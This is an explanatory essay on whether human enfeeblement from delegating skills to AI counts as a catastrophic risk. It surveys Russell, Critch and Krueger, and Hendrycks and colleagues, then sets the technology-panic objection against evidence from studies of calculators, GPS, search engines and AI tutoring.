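# The case against ranking human enfeeblement among catastrophic AI risks, and the replies

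## What enfeeblement means and how it came to be listed as a catastrophic risk

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means a society-wide loss of skill, judgement and capacity for self-government that comes from delegating to machines. Someone who cannot find the way home without a phone has lost one skill, but a neighbour can still give directions. An enfeebled society would have lost so many skills, in so many people, that it could not run its own affairs if the machines stopped or went wrong. Several surveys of AI risk list enfeeblement beside engineered pandemics, deceptive AI systems and machines that seek power. Critics may accept that people lose abilities they stop using, but they doubt that the loss belongs on a list of catastrophes.

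Four terms about skills recur in the dispute. Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a notebook, a map app or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. It does not necessarily weaken a skill. Writing a shopping list, for example, does not make a cook worse at cooking. Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of a skill that a person or profession once had. A translator with twenty years' experience who now only corrects machine drafts risks this. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place because a tool did the work that would have provided the practice. Her apprentice, who has never translated a page without the machine, risks this. A test of unaided performance measures how well a person does a task without the tool. Both translators might get the same poor score, even though she could refresh an old skill and he would have to start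 from nothing.

### From a cruise ship to a list of hazards

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that people might gradually lose the know-how that keeps their civilisation going and end up as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" (quoted in Rousse, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, 2026). The passengers are comfortable, but they do not steer and could not take over if they had to. Russell thought the remedy had to be cultural as well as technical, and he proposed an ethos of "autonomy, agency, and ability".

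Russell returned to the subject in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay mostly about the problem of controlling machines that pursue fixed objectives. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Near the end, he argues that humanity would not necessarily be safe even if researchers overcame every obstacle to this plan. People could still become "a race of lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled" while machines manage everything, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Well-designed machines might foresee this and hold back so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and people may choose to build machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them. In Russell's account, enfeeblement therefore remains a danger even when machines do what their owners want.

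In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed twenty-nine directions of AI research for their bearing on human extinction and formally sorted the dangers into two tiers. Tier 1 holds events that could end humanity directly, in which somebody deploys an AI technology so powerful that humanity can neither stop nor survive its effects. Tier 2 holds "hazardous social conditions" that make a Tier 1 event more likely. The four conditions are reckless races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, impaired public discussion of the risks, and human enfeeblement, which is labeled "Type 2c".

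Critch and Krueger define Type 2c as the scenarios in which people grow "physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference" from AI. This is broader than most later definitions because it covers bodies as well as minds, and interference as well as help. Such weakness could lead to extinction because each generation inherits hazardous technologies, including AI. If individuals and institutions have become worse at making decisions, they are more likely to mishandle these technologies. That would raise the odds of four of the five Tier 1 events, all except the deliberate release of a dangerous system.

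Critch and Krueger use the word "existential" only for extinction. They set aside futures in which humans survive without flourishing, partly to avoid arguing over what would make a future second-rate. They call enfeeblement a serious risk to the value of present human society, but they include it in their scheme because it makes extinction more likely. They also recommend that societies agree on ways to track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that somebody would notice a widespread decline. They concede that most research then available on the mental effects of internet and media use was observational, which made it hard to draw clear policy advice from it.

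Enfeeblement moved up a level two years later in Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to existential risk for machine-learning researchers. The paper names eight hazards, which it labels speculative and does not sort into tiers: weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics (a decline in public reasoning under misinformation and manipulation), proxy misspecification (AI that over-optimizes a faulty goal), value lock-in, emergent functionality (abilities that appear without warning), deception, and power-seeking behaviour. Business Insider reprinted the hazards for general readers, with "human enfeeblement" second.

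Hendrycks and Mazeika define enfeeblement as the gradual loss of know-how as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern and becomes completely dependent on machines". They compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines wait on idle humans aboard a spaceship. In an appendix, they describe how this happens. As AI does more and more work faster and cheaper than people can, organisations voluntarily hand over control to keep up. Workers lose their economic role and find it hard to re-enter an industry once AI has automated much of it, which leaves few people with a reason to learn anything difficult. Critch and Krueger had treated economic displacement as a separate danger, but here it is a cause of enfeeblement. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the outcome bad because people would have less control over the future.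 They also consider it morally undesirable according to objective list theory, the view that some things, such as knowledge and skill, are good for people whether or not they want them.

Most outsiders are likely to meet the version from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Hendrycks directs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause into malicious use, AI races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. It puts enfeeblement under AI races, in a passage on the automated economy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expect "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup. They argue that as society becomes faster and more complicated, partly because of AI, the only workable way to cope may be to rely on AI still more. People end up without their know-how or an understanding of how civilisation works, and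 the paper's conclusion is that humanity in that state is not flourishing and "is no longer in effective control".

The lotus eaters in Russell's essay hand over their work because effort is unpleasant, whereas in the Center's account a firm that wants its staff to keep their skills may still have to automate because a rival will. A culture that prizes effort could help with the problem Russell describes, but under competitive pressure it would lose out to less scrupulous competitors unless firms and governments also found a way to coordinate.

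Later taxonomies have kept enfeeblement but classified it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classifies it as a systemic risk, meaning a harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society without any single system misbehaving. Within that group it is an accumulative risk, which builds up through many small decisions that each seem "rational in isolation". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), an MIT project, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Enfeeblement appears in subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers the risk that people who delegate key decisions may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". That subdomain is in the human-computer interaction domain,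 along with overreliance on chatbots, while weapons and AI systems with conflicting goals are in other domains. Slattery and colleagues note that the repository could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so a listing there is evidence that someone has named the risk but not of how it ranks.

Writers also disagree about what people would lose. Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks Russell identified a real danger but misdescribed it. In his view, the loss of knowledge matters less than the erosion of the capacity to care, by which he means a set of skills that people keep only by using them: being struck by what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. A society could therefore keep its engineers and still be enfeebled in his sense. The discussion below uses the more common sense, the loss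 of skill, judgement and self-government, because that is the sense in which enfeeblement came to be listed as a catastrophic risk.

### Harms, catastrophes, existential risks and risk factors

The dispute over enfeeblement is largely about which of four terms fits it. A harm is any damage to anyone, such as the loss of a person's savings after following a chatbot's bad advice. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society, but writers draw the line in different places. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Their examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure and refer to devastating consequences for vast numbers of people.

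Hendrycks and Mazeika use "existential risk" to mean one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would an oppressive world government that nobody could ever remove, even if it killed few people. A catastrophe is therefore existential if humanity could never recover from it, whatever the death toll. A risk factor is a condition that makes other disasters more likely or worse without being the disaster itself. Drunkenness is a risk factor for car crashes, for example, though most drunk people never crash. Type 2c in the ARCHES report is a risk factor in this sense.

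Hendrycks and Mazeika take a formula from general risk analysis that shows where each idea fits:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The formula is notional. The multiplication sign means only that the terms interact, so the formula isn't meant for calculating a number. "Hazard" stands for how severe and how common the source of danger is. In driving, for example, slowing down reduces the hazard, taking safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. These three terms, in the numerator, cover the danger up to the moment of the crash and the body's protection in it. The denominator, ability to cope, covers what happens afterwards, such as whether an ambulance comes and whether the hospital has a surgeon. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that humanity's ability to cope might be zero if it lost control of a strong AI system, and the risk would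 then grow without limit.

Enfeeblement can enter this formula in two places, and writers who do not say which they mean cause a good deal of confusion. It can be the hazard itself, as in Russell's picture of the lotus eaters, where the decline is the thing to fear. It can also affect the other terms. A population that has lost its judgement is more vulnerable to a pandemic, a war or a failing power grid, and less able to cope afterwards, just as the same number of car crashes does more harm in a town that has closed its hospital.

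### The argument in five steps

None of the texts above sets out its case as a formal argument. Put in order, their claims come to this:

1. People and organisations delegate more and more tasks to AI.
2. Their unaided ability at those tasks falls.
3. The fall spreads through society and reaches the skills that society needs to run itself.
4. Society cannot undo the loss.
5. The result is bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

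People delegate tasks to AI because it is convenient, as Russell describes, and because of competition, as the Center for AI Safety describes. If they then stop practising those tasks, older people lose skills they had (deskilling) and younger people never acquire them (never-skilling). Delegation does not always lead to this, because a person may offload one task to practise another, or keep up a skill for pleasure.

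The third and largest step extends the argument from particular people and tasks to a whole society and its essential functions. Grey and Segerie describe two ways a society could become enfeebled: enough individuals decline, or institutions change. When organisations let AI decide on hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and legal matters, the officials who used to exercise judgement on a person's behalf disappear, and everyone who deals with those organisations loses power, even if their own minds stay sharp.

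For the fourth step, Grey and Segerie rely on a feedback loop in which weaker abilities lead to more dependence, which weakens abilities further. They add that the loop becomes harder to escape because people may lose the ability to tell when an AI's recommendation is inappropriate, which is their main way of noticing that something has gone wrong. Past some threshold, Grey and Segerie write, "reversal becomes practically impossible", even if the danger is by then obvious. The two reasons already given for the fifth step are that such people would not be flourishing and would no longer control their future.

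Critch and Krueger make a shorter argument, which does not require the loss of skill to be permanent. Even if the grandchildren of a careless generation would have relearned everything, they may never be born if that generation mishandles a sufficiently dangerous technology. A temporary weakness can therefore cause a permanent disaster, so somebody can reject the fourth step entirely and still regard enfeeblement as a serious matter.

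Critics have raised four objections to the argument, none of which disputes step 1. Some see a technology panic, a wave of public alarm about a new technology that later looks out of proportion. They object to the inference behind steps 2 and 3. People have often reasoned from a new tool to a decline in human powers, and if that reasoning has failed before, delegation alone is a poor ground for predicting decline now. Others dispute steps 2 and 3 directly because they think the evidence is thin. They ask who has measured a fall in unaided performance and whether it extends beyond particular tasks. A third group denies step 4 because they expect people to recover. Finally, critics who find the idea moralizing deny step 5, asking whether a dependent but comfortable life is a catastrophe or merely a life that the person raising the alarm would not choose.

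The objections have different implications. If people's unaided abilities do not decline, or decline only in scattered cases, there is no society-wide problem to rank. If they decline but people can recover them, the loss may still be a grave harm, possibly a catastrophe for those who live through it. If the loss is lasting but not bad, humanity will have changed as it did when most people stopped farming.

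### Why permanence decides existential status

The fourth of the five steps determines whether enfeeblement could be an existential risk in its own right, because permanence is part of the definition of existential risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) spell out what this step would have to establish. They use failure-mode analysis, breaking down each route to disaster and asking which barriers would have to fail along it. They distinguish three existential endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never rebuild, and permanent human disempowerment. Enfeeblement might lead to the third, which could happen even if people were numerous, healthy and rich.

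Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of ever restoring it. They say that dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control are not enough. People often delegate work while keeping the power to change the rules, replace the delegate or take the job back, and the existential concern starts when they permanently lose those powers.

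They keep apart two quantities that are easy to run together. The first, H(t), stands for how much effective influence humans have at a time t, on a notional scale from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence. The second is a probability:

Q = P(humans keep or regain meaningful influence | a hazardous process F is under way)

The vertical bar means "given that". H describes the current state of affairs, and Q describes the prospects. In a society with a low H and a high Q, people have little say at present but could probably win it back. A society with a high H and a low Q still governs itself but is probably on its way to losing that ability permanently. Neither figure proves that the endpoint has arrived, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either one numerically. They also observe that failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible. To show that, one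 has to explain why recovery would remain impossible later.

A slow decline therefore carries a heavy burden of proof, but they do not let analysts drop it from the reckoning. They split the total probability of an existential outcome, E, according to whether it comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe, C:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Most discussion of AI disasters concerns the first term. Enfeeblement, as Russell and the Center for AI Safety describe it, involves no coup or single disastrous event, so it falls under the second. An analyst who leaves out the second term should state the assumption that it is zero.

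The test for permanent disempowerment concerns influence, while the usual accounts of enfeeblement begin with skill, and a society can lose one without the other. Meaningful agency, as Sienicki and Sienicki use the term, requires institutions through which people can challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works. It does not require people to understand every part of the systems around them. A society that has forgotten long division still has influence if it can change who supplies its calculators. Even a society full of able engineers could meet the definition of permanent disempowerment if no institution remained through which they could alter what the machines do.

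## The objection that enfeeblement repeats earlier technology panics

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BCE, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who invents writing and offers it to a king named Thamus. Thamus expects learners to stop using their memories and become forgetful, and to have "the show of wisdom without the reality". The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It* (2026), a magazine essay about handing mental work to chatbots, opens with this passage. Thamus's complaint contains much of the modern argument about enfeeblement, including the worry that people will not notice the loss because the tool makes them look well informed.

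Writing spread anyway, and few people now think that literacy made humanity stupider. People made similar complaints about many later inventions. In 1565 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained that the printing press was bombarding people with information. Eighteenth-century critics worried about a mania for reading novels. Twentieth-century critics raised similar worries about radio, comic books, television and the pocket calculator, and the search engine came next.

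The objection is that people have repeatedly predicted that a new tool would ruin minds, and society did not become less capable, so the same prediction about AI is probably wrong too. In *Technopanics*, Thierer (2013) uses the title word for these episodes, meaning intense public, political and academic responses to a new technology. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, about the campaign against social media companies argued that so many earlier panics "failed the test of time" that people should be even more wary of the current one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has applied the idea to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. It describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears rise, peak and then decline as the public gets to know the technology, and it advises policymakers to temporarily pause regulation aimed at generative AI.

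The objection depends only on the claims that people who felt just as sure about the dangers of radio and comics were wrong, and that whatever made them feel sure is probably influencing fears about AI. Its proponents don't have to show that AI is harmless.

### Why the alarm keeps returning

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the University of Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben, gives the fullest account of how these panics work. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and published her results in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used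 their phones.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages, named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever:

1. **Panic creation.** A device spreads quickly, often into children's free time. People tend to assume that technology drives social change by itself and that society can do little to steer it. They therefore blame the device for whatever is already worrying them, such as teenage violence. Editors, clergy and politicians then present it as a threat, usually to some group other than their own.
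2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry, but they leave the search for a solution to scientists, whom they fund and commission.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last device, so they start with the crudest question, which is whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which children, which content and which uses matter, and whether troubled children simply use the device more.
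4. **No progress, new panic.** The answers come too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology attracts the public's attention, and researchers begin again at the crude question.

Research on AI shows signs of the third stage. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical papers on digital technology and another 22 on AI. Most of the AI papers had no citation links to the older literature. Nearly all the AI studies took measurements only once, and they relied more heavily on self-reports than the older studies did.

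Orben's cycle explains why alarm returns and why research keeps restarting, but it does not show that the earlier alarms were false, which the objection also requires. In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio and comics because something newer came along, not because evidence had settled the matter, and scientists left the old questions half answered. She also writes that genuinely harmful technologies may not yet exist but that it is "just a matter of time" until they do.

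Her advice is nearly the opposite of the think tank's. By the time a technology's harms are plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. She therefore wants governments to act on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and keep adjusting their policies. In a later paper in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias complain that research is sometimes "unusable" because it now lags so far behind the technology, and that companies distributed generative AI to millions of people before completing basic safety tests.

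The psychology paper *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* presents evidence that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. This supports the objection by suggesting that alarm is partly a reaction to unfamiliarity and so is weak evidence of harm. But if familiarity calms people whether or not a tool is harmful, their later calm is equally weak evidence of safety. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles" that ran from early portable cameras to drones and wearable devices, each ending when society got used to the technology. People may, for example, have got used to strangers photographing them and still lost some of the privacy they had before.

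So the history of opinion cannot settle whether the alarms were false. The skills themselves have to be measured.

### What happened to the skills

Educational researchers have tested the worry about calculators many times. Hembree and Dessart (1986) statistically combined the results of 79 classroom studies in a meta-analysis, and Ellington (2003) did the same with 54. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI does to human abilities, reports that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills in both analyses. In *Calculator Use*, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American professional body, synthesizes nearly 200 studies and concludes that calculators help pupils understand mathematical concepts without harming skill development.

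This research is the best evidence for the objection, but its favorable findings depend on when and how children use calculators. Bethany Rittle-Johnson, a psychologist whose experiment Vanderbilt University reported in *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, but thought a calculator was fine after that, even for basic multiplication facts. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews research on teaching, found that calculators can boost pupils' calculation skills if teachers use them thoughtfully, and recommended that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day. In 2008 the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel warned that fluency would suffer to the degree that calculators kept children from learning to do arithmetic automatically, according to The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators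 add up*.

There is less evidence on the long-term effects of using calculators in class. Cambridge Mathematics describes one extended classroom project that had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results. It notes that there have been few comparative studies and that pupils' use of calculators at home makes the effects harder to judge. It also reports that pupils in a project called CAN were more likely than other pupils to do sums in their heads afterwards.

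All these pupils were still taught arithmetic, with calculators added to their lessons, whereas people who worry about enfeeblement expect AI to replace practice. The studies did not test what happens when a school hands out calculators and stops teaching arithmetic. They show that a society can adopt a powerful tool without losing the skill, provided that it keeps teaching the skill.

The evidence on search engines is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Google effects on memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded from four studies that hard questions make people think of computers, and that people who expect to be able to look something up later remember less of the information itself and more about where to find it. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* compares this to a husband turning to his wife when somebody asks him for a friend's birthday.

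In 2018 Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social-science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including one of these. They gave people a block of difficult trivia questions, then timed how quickly they could name the colour a word was printed in. If the questions had made people think of computers, computer-related words should have distracted and slowed them. They found no reliable difference. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round and 0.45 for both rounds together. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually look for a value below 0.05.) A second team also failed to find the effect, and reported this in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*.

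Both attempts tested the colour-naming result, so they weaken the claim that hard questions make people think of computers. They do not affect the claim that matters for enfeeblement, that people remember less when they expect to look things up. Margondai and colleagues sensibly decline to use the 2011 paper as evidence of harm, but it would be just as wrong to count it as a refuted alarm.

There is much more data on how digital technology affects ageing minds. In *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, Benge and Scullin (2025) tested the "digital dementia" hypothesis, which holds that a lifetime of exposure to digital devices damages cognition. They pooled 57 observational studies covering 411,430 adults, whose average age was 68.7 at the start. The odds of cognitive impairment among users of digital technology were 0.42 times the odds among non-users (95% confidence interval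 0.35 to 0.52). As a hypothetical example, if 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In the studies that followed people over time, for six years on average, users also declined at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users.

These differences persisted when Benge and Scullin adjusted for income, education, health and similar factors, and when they kept only the best studies. They are large enough to make a general "digital dementia" unlikely in this generation. But the studies did not assign smartphones at random. Someone whose memory is beginning to fail may give up online banking and then appear in the data as an impaired non-user. Benge and Scullin call for more work on the direction of causation.

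The sample also limits what anyone can infer about AI. These people learned to write letters, read maps and add up bills decades before they owned a computer, so at most the data show that digital tools did not seriously impair minds that had already developed. The data contain almost nothing on never-skilling. A dementia diagnosis is also a poor measure of whether a person can still do a particular task without the tool, since someone without dementia may be very bad at finding the way across town.

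The clearest evidence to the contrary concerns navigation. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) analysed data from 50 young adults in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. The drivers explored virtual mazes without guidance. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids, and the drivers had to learn which paths held an object. The experimenters then paired the paths differently, which changed the view. Drivers who had learned where the objects lay in relation to the landscape could still find them, but those who had learned a rule such as "go left at the pyramids" went wrong.

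Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first of these trials (r = −0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze, with the same correlation. Each correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Dahmani and Bohbot's table holds 55 correlations between GPS habits and navigation. Sixteen were statistically significant, and all pointed towards worse navigation. That is more than expected by chance, though the measures overlap and the effects in the full sample are small.

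The part of the study that people cite as evidence of decline is much weaker. Three years later, 13 of the 50 participants returned for an unplanned follow-up. Those who had used GPS more since the first test had declined more on one trial of the maze (r = −0.68), but with so few people the confidence interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower and so were not compensating for a weakness. But self-ratings are a doubtful measure of actual ability. In the same data, people who rated their sense of direction highly did worse on one of the maze tests. When Dahmani and Bohbot checked whether a worsening sense of direction was associated with more GPS use over the three years, the confidence interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which excludes almost no possible correlation.

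Later studies have found similar links. *How is GPS used?* lists several in which people who used or depended on GPS more were worse at learning the layout of new places, or more anxious about finding their way. People may lose the ability through lack of practice, or poor navigators may turn to GPS. Probably both happen, but the data do not show how much each contributes. Any loss would also be narrow. A city whose residents cannot find their way without a phone would have a problem if the satellites failed, but it could still pass laws and run its hospitals.

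### Whether generative AI belongs with the older tools

An induction is only as good as its comparison class, the set of past cases it generalizes from. People in this dispute choose that set themselves, and the answer depends heavily on which cases they include.

Most of the episodes in Orben's history concern what children did in their free time. Critics thought that novels encouraged immorality, that radio frayed the nerves and that comics and television made young people violent. The children Preston studied were not using the radio to do mental work for them. The poor record of predicting violence from comic books is evidence that adults tend to panic, but it is very weak evidence about whether people lose an ability when a machine takes it over. Restricting the comparison to tools that took over a mental task leaves only a handful, chiefly writing, calculators, search engines and satellite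 navigation, and their record is mixed.

The list of past technology panics also has a selection problem. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* describes old complaints about corrupting technologies as "entertaining to review", which is why people collect them. Warnings about leaded petrol and asbestos turned out to be right, and collections of technology panics leave them out. Because these collections include only the alarms that now look silly, they can't show how often such alarms are false.

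Defenders of the enfeeblement argument can also choose cases that suit them. They may group generative AI with cockpit automation and AI-assisted colonoscopy, where researchers have reported some loss of skill among professionals. Neither side has a neutral rule for deciding which grouping is right, but both can say which feature of a tool determines whether it weakens people's skills, and then look for evidence to support that claim.

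Writers who distinguish generative AI from earlier technologies most often say that it composes the thought itself. Someone using a notebook or calculator still decides what to write down or which sum to do, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an argument against a proposed bypass is also given the choice of facts, their order and the conclusion. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept much of the objection. They write that people have always relied on outside supports, which often reorganised and specialised mental work without any overall decline. They think generative AI differs because it performs "epistemic labor" itself by explaining, synthesising evidence, weighing alternatives and recommending an action. It also combines searching, filtering and summarising in a single step, so the user has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. Even so, they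 attribute the danger to careless delegation and think that better design could avoid it.

Margondai and colleagues make the same distinction and add that generative AI, unlike a calculator, adapts to its user. They call this argument "currently a hypothesis with early, methodologically limited support". Žnidarič and colleagues found a pattern that fits it. Among the studies they collected, those of older digital technology were mostly about attention, memory and self-control, while those of AI were mostly about critical thinking, creativity and performance on particular tasks. They suggest that the risk may be moving from scattered attention to the loss of higher skills. But the pattern may instead reflect what researchers chose to measure, since anyone studying a machine that writes essays will naturally ask about critical thinking. Žnidarič and colleagues also deliberately collected only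 negative findings, to describe how bad the harm could be, so their review cannot show whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

An obvious reply to the claim of novelty is that people have long delegated composition to other people. Ministers have speechwriters, and company directors have analysts who decide which facts reach the boardroom. Society has survived any enfeeblement this caused. The reply is convincing for individual users but less so for a whole society, because a speechwriter keeps the skill alive by practising it and can train a successor. When a machine writes the speech, perhaps nobody practises. AI would therefore be different because it can take over composition for everyone at once, including speechwriters.

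The reply has some force, though it rests more on a plausible mechanism than on measured decline. It gives a reason to expect the record of earlier technology panics to be an imperfect guide to AI enfeeblement, but leaves open how much that should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

### What ten false alarms are worth

A worked example helps here. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that there have been ten past alarms about tools that would damage people's abilities, and that all ten proved false. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next one is true. If *s* of the *n* alarms so far were true, then

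P(next alarm is true) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 10, this gives 1/12, or about 8%. The rule in effect adds two extra cases, one true alarm and one false, so the probability of a true alarm stays above zero after any finite run of false ones. It also assumes that the next case is a random draw from the same class as the others.

Now suppose that AI has a feature, such as composing the thought for everyone, that is five times likelier to be present when an alarm is true than when it is false. The simplest way to take this into account is to use odds. A chance of 1 in 12 is the same as odds of 1 to 11. Multiplying by five gives

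5 × 1/11 = 5/11

Odds of 5 to 11 are a probability of 5/16. So a person can accept that every earlier alarm was false and still reasonably think this one has about a 31% chance of being true, because the new feature raises the estimate that the poor record lowered.

The result depends mostly on the factor of five, which cannot be estimated from the history because this example has no true alarms in which to check how common the feature is. Someone who thinks the feature makes no difference uses a factor of one and stays at 8%. A factor of two gives 15%, and a factor of twenty gives 65%. People who disagree about whether AI is "just another calculator" are mostly disagreeing about this factor, and only evidence on how generative AI affects unaided performance could resolve their disagreement.

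The count of zero true alarms is also disputable, because earlier tools had real drawbacks that people accepted. The Baffler's essay argues that Thamus "had a point", since modern people probably lack the capacity for memory of their ancestors, who relied on vast oral traditions. This is a reasonable guess, but no one tested the memory of Plato's contemporaries. The GPS studies are a better-documented case of the same kind. If three of the ten alarms count as true because a skill did fade, Laplace's rule gives 4/12, or 33%, and the factor of five then raises it to 71%.

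The reply that people accepted the losses from earlier technologies counts an alarm as correct if people got worse at something. Literate societies did get worse at reciting epics, but they became far better at law, science and administration, and gained more capacity than they lost. The reply therefore supports the second step of the enfeeblement argument, that unaided ability falls, but weakens the third, that the fall reaches the skills a society needs to run itself. People who use the history of writing to show that the loss is real have to explain why the loss from AI would leave society worse off overall when the loss from writing did not.

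None of these figures is the probability of a permanent catastrophe. The 31% is the chance that the tool does some real damage to people's abilities. A catastrophe would need the damage to spread to the skills on which self-government depends, and then to last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the damage has a one-in-five chance of spreading that far, and that if it does there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody can undo it. Then the probability of a lasting, society-wide loss is

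0.31 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. A different pair of guesses would give a very different result. The ten false alarms bear only on the 0.31, and give no help with how far a real loss would spread or how long it would last.

No earlier tool produced a catastrophe, but ten cases are weak evidence about rare events. If every new tool carried a 2% chance of permanent disaster, ten in a row would still pass without one about 82% of the time (0.98^10). A clean record of that length therefore does little to distinguish a 2% risk from no risk. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that new tools usually ruin societies, which some of the old alarmists seem to have believed.

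Survivorship weakens the record further, because if some tool had caused human extinction, no historian would be left to record a true alarm. The record would look clean however large the risk had been. This point is weaker for enfeeblement than for extinction. An enfeebled people would still exist, and if only one country had declined, its neighbours would have noticed. A loss that happened everywhere at once would be harder to see, since nobody outside it could make the comparison, but that has not been the situation with any tool on the list. Survivorship therefore gives no positive reason to expect a disaster, but it does make the clean record weak evidence against the very worst outcomes.

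Losing a skill could also do more harm now than when most of these alarms were raised. Critch and Krueger worried that a weakened generation would mishandle dangerous technologies, and for most of the time since Plato, no technology could have ended humanity if mishandled. If Thamus was right and his subjects' memories did decay, they might have lost some poems and genealogies. A similar decline in judgement among the people responsible for engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons could be far more harmful.

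## Experiments on whether AI help weakens unaided performance

Generative AI is too recent for anyone to compare adults who grew up with it to adults who did not. Researchers have instead run short experiments in which one group practises a task with AI help, another practises without it, and both then take a test without AI. These experiments bear directly on the second step of the enfeeblement argument, that people's unaided ability falls when they delegate. Almost all the participants were learners or newcomers, so the experiments mostly concern people failing to learn a skill. Separate evidence addresses whether experienced doctors or pilots lose skills they already have.

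### Performance with the tool and learning

When a pupil fills in a worksheet with a chatbot's help, the mark measures what the two can do together. Psychologists call this performance, and use "learning" for what the pupil can still do later and alone. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises performance while leaving later unassisted ability unchanged or lower, though the results vary considerably with how the interaction is designed.

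*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known demonstration, a field experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty ordinary classes across three year groups spent four ninety-minute sessions on mathematics. Some practised as usual, some used an open chatbot that would give them answers, and some used a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the solution.

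KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more problems than pupils working alone, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the open chatbot group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practised alone, while the tutor group did about as well as them. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would therefore have overestimated how much it improved unaided performance.

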